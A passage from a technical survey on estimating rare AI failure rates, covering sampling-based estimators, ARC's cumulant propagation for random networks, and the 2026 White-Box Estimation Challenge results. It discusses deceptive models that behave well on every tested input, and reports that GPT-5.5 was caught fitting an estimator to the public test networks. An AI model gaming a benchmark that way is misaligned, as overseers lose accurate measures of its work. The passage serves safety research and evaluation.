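The first term becomes small once failures are common. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the altered model distorts the relative frequency of the different ways to fail. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 10⁻⁷ and in another with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the altered model produces the first failure half the time and the second almost never, it will nearly always give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷. Repeated runs will agree closely, even though the estimate is only about a tenth of the true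 failure probability.

Yang and colleagues also point out that building and tuning the unsafe model in Angell's method requires examples of the bad behaviour, which may be hard to get if the behaviour is very rare. Their method trains a copy of the model towards the failure by raising a signal that is easier to increase than the failure itself. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model.

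They tested more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion weights. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even counting the compute used for training. Its estimates were still imprecise. For GPT-2 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, 95% of them were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The method also isn't guaranteed to find every way the model can fail.

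Physicists at the University of Nottingham took their methods from molecular simulation. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a model with eight million weights that writes children's stories. They gave it one fixed opening and estimated how often it would continue with text far too difficult for a child. Their sampler cuts the current story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The rule for accepting makes each story x appear in proportion to

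P(x) · exp(−λφ(x))

where φ is a standard readability score and λ sets how strongly the sampler favours difficult text (negative values) or easy text (positive ones). The team ran the sampler at many values of λ and combined the runs statistically to recover the original probabilities.

With about 400 million tokens, this method reached events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did with the same number. Google processes a billion tokens every few seconds, though a large model needs far more computation per token than a small one. The estimates for the rarest texts were rough, and Dorman and colleagues trusted some of them only to the right order of magnitude. A more basic difficulty is that the sampler needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. Readability provides one, but "the agent deleted the database" is either true or false. Even with such a score, the method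 found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵ when Yang and colleagues tested it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model and needs no extra training. The method periodically gives more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem, from the model's internal activations, to be heading for the failure.

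### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, at MIT and the company Goodfire, also use an unsafe version of the model but don't reweight its answers. Their post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) describes a way to blend the two models' logits token by token:

logits(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · unsafe

The blended model is the original model at α = 1 and the unsafe one at α = 0. The researchers noticed that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. They find the α where the rate reaches 50%, using ten answers at each step, then move back towards the original model, sampling up to 100 answers at each step until none comply. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extend it to α = 1 to get the estimate. If the blended model complied 30% of the time at α = 0.6 and 3% at α = 0.7,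 the original would comply about 0.003% of the time, or once in 33,000 answers.

The test used Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion weights, and standard harmful requests it had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The method matched the AUROC of naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and also beat importance sampling.

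This measures how well the method sorts requests into riskier and safer ones, which is easier than getting each probability right. The importance sampling it beat was also fairly weak. It drew answers from the fully unsafe model, and Angell and colleagues had found that tuning the unsafe model gives better estimates. The method relies on the line staying straight, a pattern that has been observed but that no theory explains. If the line bends close to the original model, more samples will not correct the error. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it may bend in other settings.

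### Use in release decisions

None of these studies reports that a developer has used such an estimate to decide whether to release a model. Jones and colleagues designed their forecasts to inform release decisions and suggested using them to monitor models already in use, but they report doing neither. They tested one practical use, choosing which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. Using the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts led to the better choice 79% of the time.

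Angell and colleagues also propose using their method in deployment decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded the project a grant, and Dorman and colleagues acknowledge support from the British government, so officials have some interest in this work.

Developers already have what most of these methods require, including the weights and often a less safe version of the model. Deciding what to count is harder. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, even a perfect estimator will give a failure rate of about one in 10,000 for a model that fails once in a million. The estimate also depends on the choice of prompts, because ordinary rewordings can change it by several orders of magnitude.

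## Cumulant propagation, an estimator derived from heuristic arguments

Unlike these estimators, which all run a model many times, cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output without running it. The method, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in May 2026, starts from the network's weights and calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. It is the clearest case of a working algorithm derived from the theory of heuristic arguments, although so far it works only on networks with random weights.

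### An appendix without experiments

Christiano and colleagues described the algorithm in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They used it to estimate the average output of circuits that only add and multiply, given independent standard Gaussian inputs. The simplest version, mean propagation, keeps only an estimated mean for each gate. Means add exactly at an addition gate. At a multiplication gate, the method assumes its two inputs are independent and multiplies their means.

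That assumption soon fails. If z is a standard Gaussian, mean propagation estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. The remedy is to track covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together, because

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

One of the paper's circuits multiplies z₁ + z₂ by 1 + z₂. These factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the average of their product as 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1, and the correct average is 1.

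Tracking covariances through a multiplication requires knowing how three quantities vary together, tracking those three-way relationships requires knowing how four do, and so on. Cumulants organize these relationships by the number of quantities involved. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and each later one measures the part of an interaction among several quantities that smaller groups of them don't account for. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some chosen order and sets the rest to zero, as they would be for a Gaussian. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. An "argument" is then a list of the cumulants worth tracking.

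Christiano and colleagues offered the algorithm mainly as an illustration and reported no experiments, though they had tried the covariance version on small random circuits and shallow networks and found it much more reasonable than tracking means alone. Their priority at the time was to stop it from giving negative estimates for squares. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the algorithm doesn't track the covariance of X and Z, it sets it to zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. The natural guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. They could fix this case, but for higher cumulants they knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in computation.

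### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its target to outperforming random sampling given the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding whether an estimate was good enough.

The post illustrates how knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a program that checks a model's outputs for catastrophes raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million outputs. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, their probabilities can be estimated separately and multiplied to give 10⁻¹⁸. A million runs for each condition would give only a rough estimate, with about one example of each, but even a hundred times as many would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁸ runs needed to sample the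 alarm directly. The hard part is establishing independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It says that for any type of network there is an estimator that can compete with N random runs, as long as it also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be at most about as long as the list of weights. The estimator may take about as long as the N runs would, and its squared error must be no greater than that of sampling:

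(variance of the output) / N

To prevent an explanation from simply stating the answer, the full version of the principle has the estimator use the same explanation to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version also requires that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, with about as much computation as the training itself.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that an estimate may never rely on unexamined cases resembling examined ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a program with n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and a check of 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each checked input and still 0 for the rest. This seems perverse, and it is badly wrong if the program always outputs 1. ARC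 replies that a short explanation of such a pattern should exist, and that the estimate should change once the estimator is given that explanation. The rule makes more sense for a deceptive model, which may behave well on every input that anyone tries.

In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some facts have no explanation. If a program depends on ten input bits and happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations, an estimator can do little except check them. ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but no theorem supports this yet. One surprising consequence of the principle is that it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

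The evidence so far comes from random problems, which have no structure to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes methods that roughly match or beat sampling on several of these, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. ARC is further behind on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. (A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs.)

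### The algorithm, layer by layer

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* applies the principle to multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network. Each layer has n neurons. It multiplies the activations from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, W, and then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives one particular set of weights and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. The version that tracks means and covariances works as follows:

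1. Start with the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Apply the weights. If μ is the list of means and Σ the table of variances and covariances, the new ones are Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the ReLU. Treat the number z that arrives at each neuron as Gaussian, and use a formula to find the mean and variance of max(z, 0).
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by c₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the chances that each neuron's input is positive.
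5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the final weights, and report the means.

All the error comes from steps 3 and 4. Higher-order versions reduce it by also tracking third and higher cumulants. They expand the activation function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which are designed for Gaussians, and each cumulant adds correction terms.

A network with two neurons shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Let h₁ and h₂ be the ReLUs of two independent standard Gaussians, and suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(h₁ − h₂, 0). Each h has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance σ² = 1 − 1/π = 0.682. If the difference were Gaussian, the neuron's average output would be

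σ/√(2π) = 0.329

The next correction would use the third cumulant, but the third cumulants of h₁ and h₂ cancel in the difference. The fourth cumulants add up. Each is 0.280, so κ₄ = 0.559, and the correction is

−κ₄ / (24σ³√(2π)) = −0.017

This lowers the estimate to 0.313. The exact answer is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the Gaussian estimate is 17% too high and the corrected one is 11% too high. Both estimates are poor because h₁ and h₂ are both zero a quarter of the time, which gives h₁ − h₂ a spike at exactly zero. A Gaussian has no such spike, and adding one more cumulant describes it badly.

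The spike disappears in a wide layer. Replace the two neurons with n, give half of them positive weights and half negative, and scale the weights so that the variance of the sum is still 0.682. Each weight then has size √(2/n). Fourth cumulants grow with the fourth power of the weights, so the total is

n × (2/n)² × 0.280 = 1.12/n

With 256 neurons this is 0.004, and the correction shrinks from 0.017 to about 0.0001. The Gaussian estimate is still 0.329, but it is now almost exactly right because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, roughly independent terms is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term. The algorithm relies on this at every layer.

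### Two details and where they came from

In a deeper network, neurons share inputs, so they are not quite independent. Their covariance after the activation function is exactly a power series in their covariance before it. For two different neurons, the covariance before activation is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms are small and step 4 keeps only the first. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1 at any width, so dropping the later terms there causes an error that extra width doesn't reduce. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, as in step 3, and treats similar cases among the higher cumulants the same way.

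When the highest order tracked, K, is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarises the next order. For K = 1, this is the average variance across the layer. The mean output of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input, so an algorithm that tracked only means would have to assume a value for that variance.

With both details, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. When ARC removed them, the error stopped falling with width, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling.

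The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) states that ARC discovered these details only because it had reorganised its research around beating sampling. This is ARC's own account, but it is believable. None of the six properties ARC listed in 2022 measures how accurate an estimate is, so an estimator could satisfy all of them and still be inaccurate. Comparing the estimator with sampling exposes an error that doesn't shrink. The algorithm is still theory-first, because ARC derived both details from an analysis of the errors and confirmed them by experiment. But the theory had been available for about three years before a measurable target made it productive.

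Other researchers had also developed much of the algorithm without heuristic arguments, as the May 2026 paper acknowledges. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU with Gaussian input in 1999. Gast and Roth carried means and variances through deep networks in 2018, and Wright and colleagues derived the full covariance formula in 2024. Much of this work was about how uncertainty about an input affects a network's output. Fischer and colleagues came closest in 2022, the year of ARC's appendix. They explained how to carry cumulants through multilayer perceptrons with the same kind of series, and they used covariances to train small models to recognise handwritten digits. ARC added a general method for cumulants of any order, an analysis of the errors, and a faster way to store the higher cumulants. ARC's theory led to the algorithm, but the simpler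 versions would have existed without it.

### Results on random networks

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². ARC proved that its fastest version needs only n/ε², a factor of n fewer, provided that the depth is fixed and ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks agreed with it. Much of the speed comes from replacing the full table of third cumulants, which has about 17 million entries for 256 neurons, with a representation whose size grows with n² instead of n³.

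The theorem doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the advantage appears, so ARC tested networks up to 256 neurons wide. It obtained reference values from about 17 billion runs of each network. With two hidden layers at width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and in some cases the algorithm reached the same error with fewer than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, an established technique that spreads samples more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

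For the rare-event test, a switch that turns on only when its input exceeds 3 replaced the last ReLU, so the average output is the probability that the switch turns on. The third-order version of cumulant propagation used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000. It beat all the alternatives until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the one-in-5,700 threshold.

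The closest competing method estimated the first three cumulants of the switch's input from samples and then extrapolated in the same way, so calculating the cumulants from the weights was itself an advantage. ARC did not test importance sampling, which had outperformed its own methods in the 2024 study of language models. Importance sampling would be a natural comparison here, since the inputs are Gaussian and the switch's input rises smoothly towards the threshold. The results show a large improvement over ordinary sampling, but they do not establish an improvement over the best sampling method available.

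ARC also used the estimates to train a network with hidden layers 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. It adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce an estimate of the average gap between the two networks' outputs, without running either network on any input. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ at every step and tend to cancel out, while the algorithm's errors may keep pushing the weights in the same direction. ARC presents the experiment as a proof of concept for training models to avoid failures that never turn up in samples.

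Cumulant propagation becomes much less accurate as networks get deeper. In ARC's tests, its mean squared error grew roughly as the depth to the power K, so doubling the number of layers makes the third-order version's error about eight times larger. Sampling doesn't have this problem, and it was already more accurate than the fourth-order version with eight hidden layers at width 256. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

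In May, ARC's code for the algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling. It spent most of that time on a small share of the operations, which it performed inefficiently. The code also repeated work that the published operation counts leave out, on the grounds that better software could avoid the repetition. Leaving it out is reasonable when comparing algorithms. Outside programmers have since tried to improve on the algorithm in a contest. Its second phase used random networks 1,024 neurons wide, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

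### From random to trained networks

ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The average output of a random network is not useful in itself, but every network starts with random weights, so an estimator that works at the start might be kept accurate as training changes them. Keeping it accurate is the inductive step, which is much harder. In a random network, the high-order cumulants are small because nothing has organised the weights. Training may make particular ones large, and an algorithm that sets them to zero will then miss what the network has learned.

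ARC plans to give the estimator "advice" about which cumulants or other patterns matter, and to update it at every training step. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again, though ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated. In his 2026 post for ARC, Winer also argued that the advice must come from watching the training, because secure obfuscation, if it exists, could hide the structure of a finished network.

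Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, objected in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of limited size can't cover everything a large model does. It would have to cover deception and leave out unimportant details, and he didn't see what would ensure that. ARC had also been willing to accept some facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. If an explanation can include that as an assumption, it might also include the assumption that the model tells the truth.

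A researcher who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, replied in a 2026 comment that the plan had changed. ARC now wants one explanation for the whole model, with roughly as many parameters as the model itself. The explanation would describe the structure the model has learned, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by using more computing time. The explanation would assume only facts about the data, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything the model computes from those facts would need to be explained, including the value of a queen in chess. This answers the objection in principle, but the researcher concedes that it makes the plan look much more ambitious.

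Real data present a further difficulty, because people's requests to a chatbot don't follow a known formula. Winer suggests learning the distribution of inputs from examples and using mechanistic analysis only for the model. He thinks this is safe because nature has not been shaped to fool people, as the model may have been by training. ARC had spent very little time on the problem.

ARC's furthest reported progress with trained weights is on a special case from 2025, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work there. ARC's alternative method takes a set of polynomial coefficients as advice and expresses each cumulant as an infinite sum. ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme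 cases.

After the May results, Winer wrote that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use advice about structure. He added that continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign. In mid-November 2026, ARC's blog listed no later post about trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote on becoming executive director that the plan depends on two bets. He considers it very likely that everything a network computes has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

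## The 2026 contest between derived estimators and sampling

In May 2026, ARC published its results on random networks and opened a public contest to improve on them. It ran the contest, called the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Each entrant's program received the weights of a random network and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over independent standard Gaussian inputs. The program could sample, calculate from the weights, or do both. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

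The best methods in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers, were mostly variations of sampling. In Phase 2, which used wider networks with 16 layers, an estimator built on ARC's algorithm scored about 200 times better than ordinary sampling.

### The budget and the score

Each program had a budget of arithmetic operations per network, so faster hardware gave no advantage. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the Phase 1 budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations for a network 256 neurons wide. That pays for about 65,000 runs of the network, while the reference values came from about a billion. If a program went over budget on a network, AIcrowd replaced its estimates with zeros. Otherwise its score, where lower is better, was

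(mean squared error) × max(0.1, C/B)

C is the number of operations the program used, and B is the budget. In Phase 1, C also included an added amount for time spent on work the counter didn't record.

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, an entrant's write-up, explains how this rule affects sampling. Above a tenth of the budget, doubling the number of samples halves the error but doubles the operations used, so the score stays the same. Below a tenth, using fewer operations no longer improves the score. Ordinary sampling therefore could not score much below 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1, however many samples it used. A sampler could do better only by getting more accuracy from each operation.

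Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and Phase 2 offered $100,000. Four-fifths of the money was for the best scores, and the rest was for the method that ARC thought most improved its understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC said it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by AI. But it encouraged entrants to use AI models as much as they liked, partly to find out how much progress the models could make on a research problem with a clear numerical target.

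### Why cumulant propagation lost in Phase 1

The starter kit included covariance propagation, the version of ARC's algorithm that tracks only means and covariances. An estimator with the same accuracy scored 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, ten times worse than ordinary sampling. Covariance propagation needs less than 1% of the Phase 1 budget but is scored as if it used 10%, which accounts for much of the gap.

Another entrant, jamesrahenry, compared covariance propagation and sampling with equal numbers of operations, in a reply to keenanpepper's post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. The table gives propagation's error divided by sampling's error, using the median network for each shape. Propagation is more accurate where the number is below 1.

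| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the Phase 1 shape, 256 wide and 32 deep, the methods were about equal, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.38.

Propagation becomes less accurate in deeper networks because errors build up. The contest's weights are scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, and errors in the estimated means behave in much the same way. The entrant hyojun_kwon found in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) that each layer passes on the errors it receives almost undiminished and adds its own. A more accurate formula for a single layer may therefore do little to reduce the final error. On the 8-layer networks of the warm-up round, one refinement made the single-layer step about 50 times more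 accurate but changed the final error by less than 1%.

Tracking third cumulants should reduce the error, and it helped much more on shallow networks than on deep ones. Kwon ran ARC's code on three networks at each depth, all 256 wide. Compared with tracking only covariances, the third-order version cut the error by a factor of 46 at 4 layers, 55 at 8 layers, 8 at 16 layers and 1.3 at 32 layers. It increased the error on one of the 32-layer networks. ARC had found that the third-order error grew about eightfold when depth doubled, but Kwon measured nearly twelvefold growth between 16 and 32 layers. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 32 layers, even on a machine with 122 GB.

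Making one part of the calculation more accurate could also make the result worse. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes three attempts to replace the starter kit's rough formula for the covariance of two neurons. None improved the estimate, and the theoretically exact formula did worst, apparently because the rough formula's errors partly cancel those from treating activations as Gaussian.

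A much cruder correction worked better. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* reports that covariance propagation overestimates the final averages by a nearly constant factor, so multiplying them by 0.992 cuts the mean squared error about threefold. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the corrected estimator matches full third-order propagation at this depth with a five-hundredth of the computation. A second team arrived at 0.9928, but nobody has derived the factor from theory.

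Despite these failures, tracking means and covariances might still work on deep networks. When keenanpepper supplied the exact means and covariances at every layer, the remaining error was 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly five times lower than sampling achieved with the same amount of arithmetic. The formulas for a single layer were therefore good enough, but nobody had a way to keep the estimates accurate over 32 layers with little computation. keenanpepper had trained a network on half a million random examples to do this, but it still did worse than sampling. The component it was designed around used 61% of the computation and turned out to contribute nothing.

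*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* also adapts ARC's algorithm, adding an approximation for fourth cumulants that takes little compute and uses fitted coefficients. In the team's tests, the final error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order version. The score was still about 2.5 times worse than that of ordinary sampling.

### How the best published samplers worked

The simplest improvement is to run each random input x together with its opposite, −x, so that the inputs average exactly zero. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, this cut the mean squared error of the estimate from 5,000 samples from 11.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶. Adjusting the inputs so that their covariances were also exactly right lowered it to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. Both steps are standard in statistics and add almost no computation.

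The contest's ReLU networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. A formula gives the average length of a Gaussian input (about 15.98 in 256 dimensions), so the program only has to average over directions. Because random directions leave gaps and clusters, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of evenly spread directions and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

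The complete set contains 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions. With their opposites, that makes 66,048 inputs. Any two directions from different groups are also close to perpendicular, with a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. Several teams built this set or nearly the same one. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one of them proved a limit on further improvement after submitting its entry. For an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights can be more than about 0.02% better.

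Running all 66,048 inputs in the ordinary way would slightly exceed the budget, so the teams reused calculations between opposite inputs, skipped neurons that almost never fire, and multiplied matrices with methods that need fewer operations. In one team's tests, a stricter cut-off for skipping neurons reduced the number of neurons by about 7% but doubled the error.

Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined this kind of sampling with a derived estimate of the early layers, where propagation is still accurate:

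1. Run the fixed set of directions through the network and record the average activations at layer 9 and at the last layer.
2. Calculate the layer-9 averages from the weights, using cumulants and 90 coefficients fitted on other networks.
3. Take the difference between the two sets of layer-9 averages as an estimate of the sampling error there.
4. Use the recorded activations to estimate how much of that error reaches the last layer, and subtract three-quarters of it from the final averages.

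This technique, called a control variate, reduced the final error by 17.6% (95% interval 8% to 26%) on 50 networks that the team generated itself. Most of the entry's advantage over ordinary sampling therefore came from the directions and the reduced computation rather than from the derived part.

Kwon used a similar correction at layer 6 of a more ordinary sampler and measured a 2.4-fold reduction in variance. Later layers predict the final output better, but their calculated averages are less accurate. Kwon estimated that exact averages for the second-to-last layer would reduce the variance about 110-fold, so better propagation would help samplers too. *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* describes an entry that used an adapted form of ARC's cumulant propagation through layer 18, applied the correction at layer 22, and scored 1.33 × 10⁻⁷.

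The table shows public scores from Phase 1.

| Entry | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 66 | 10 times worse |
| Team Puffi, cumulants without sampling | 16.5 | 2.5 times worse |
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 | – |
| Opposite pairs with corrected covariances | 2.9 | 2.2 times better |
| skye_nygaard, fixed directions | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
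| Team Puffi, fixed directions and control variate | 0.91 | 7 times better |
| Public leader, method unpublished | 0.18 | 35 times better |

### Phase 2 and the third-order algorithm

For Phase 2, AIcrowd announced networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, a shape the organisers chose so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. They also raised the budget to about 2.2 × 10¹² operations, which is again enough for about 65,000 runs. Phase 2 tests whether ARC's algorithm works where the theory predicts it should, but the choice of shape means it can't show which route is better in general.

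The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. If the third-order error is proportional to the cube of this ratio, as ARC's results roughly suggest, it should have fallen 512-fold. Entrants measured an error of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the Phase 1 shape and 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the Phase 2 shape, a drop of about 1,900-fold. The drop was probably larger than expected because the method was breaking down so badly at 32 layers.

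The second figure comes from 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, a one-person team that published its code and methods in September while in about tenth place. ARC's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, which means a prediction of zero. Much of the cost comes from its compressed form of the third cumulants. This consists of a record of what each layer adds, and the algorithm has to carry every record through all the later layers. 504aldo made four main changes:

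1. The next layer uses only two parts of the full table of third cumulants, one number per neuron and one number per ordered pair of neurons. Rearranging the algebra to calculate just these parts brought the cost to half the budget without losing accuracy.
2. A simple rule replaced most of the calculation of fourth cumulants. It halved the error at almost no cost.
3. Records from earlier layers turned out to vary mainly in a limited number of directions, so the program stored the older ones in a smaller shared form. This cut the cost to 37% of the budget and raised the error by about 5%.
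4. Strassen's method, a known way to multiply matrices with fewer operations, reduced the cost to 25%.

The rule for fourth cumulants came from experiment. 504aldo compared the part of the fourth cumulants that affects the third with simpler quantities the program already had, and found that its off-diagonal entries were nearly proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. The constants came from a fit to eight public networks. The rule gave an error of 2.23 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ for the full calculation and 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ with neither. Adding eight other candidate terms made almost no difference. It is still not known why the rule works.

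Another entrant tested the rule in a different version of the algorithm and found that it held almost exactly at the first layer but hardly at all at the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different quantities, and corrected an error in the write-up that the test had exposed. The rule may therefore depend on a particular way of organising the calculation.

504aldo also listed 25 ideas that failed. Keeping only the records from the four most recent layers made the error nearly 50 times larger, so the older records matter even though they compress well. Learned corrections to the output gained about 1%. A search through roughly 25 papers produced no usable method.

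504aldo's finished estimator scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 220 times better than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling is a weak baseline, but even a sampler that improved on it sevenfold, as Team Puffi's did in Phase 1, would have scored about 30 times worse than the estimator.

The effect of shape is clearest in the starter kit, where covariance propagation scored ten times worse than ordinary sampling in Phase 1 but three times better in Phase 2. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that a mix of 75% covariance propagation and 25% improved sampling did better still, lowering the score by about a quarter.

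On this one task, the better route depended on the shape of the network. The strongest published entries combined derivation with a lot of experiment, in different proportions. For Team Puffi, derived estimates improved a sampler by less than a fifth. Most of the accuracy of 504aldo's entry came from ARC's equations. Going from second to third order reduced the error almost 90-fold, and the rule for fourth cumulants then halved it. Without the rearranged algebra, the third-order calculation would have exceeded the budget.

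### AI entrants, unpublished methods and final results

AI models did much of this work. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code and produced the code, experiments and text of *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*. keenanpepper credited Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, the person behind an 82-page report never opened a code editor during the contest. Several teams chose nearly the same set of directions, but one entrant suggested that such agreement may partly reflect their use of similar models, which would make it weaker as independent confirmation. Another entrant caught GPT-5.5 fitting an estimator to the public test networks.

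Only about 20 of the 311 entrants in Phase 1 published write-ups of their findings. One of them scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a description. Apart from the official scores, the entrants took most of the measurements in the write-ups themselves.

The leading methods are among those missing. AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low scores from the top of the Phase 1 table. The new leader's error was about a fifth of that of the best samplers using fixed directions. Two write-ups had shown that weighting the 129 groups of directions differently for each network could reduce the error by about that much, but only if the weights were chosen using the true answer. jamesrahenry suspects that the leader found a legitimate way to choose them. In Phase 2, the leaders on 10 September had slightly lower errors than 504aldo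 and used about 15% of the budget, compared with 504aldo's 25%. 504aldo could not explain how they had achieved this.

The public rankings were provisional. AIcrowd said in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that it ran each Phase 1 submission on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. keenanpepper calculated that only about one in 500 randomly drawn sets of networks would be as easy as the public set, so scores on other networks may be worse. For the final Phase 2 ranking, AIcrowd planned to run one chosen entry from each team on new networks.

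Submissions closed on 17 October, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. ARC and AIcrowd do not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December. They have promised a report that classifies the submitted methods.

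## Four older tools and where they came from

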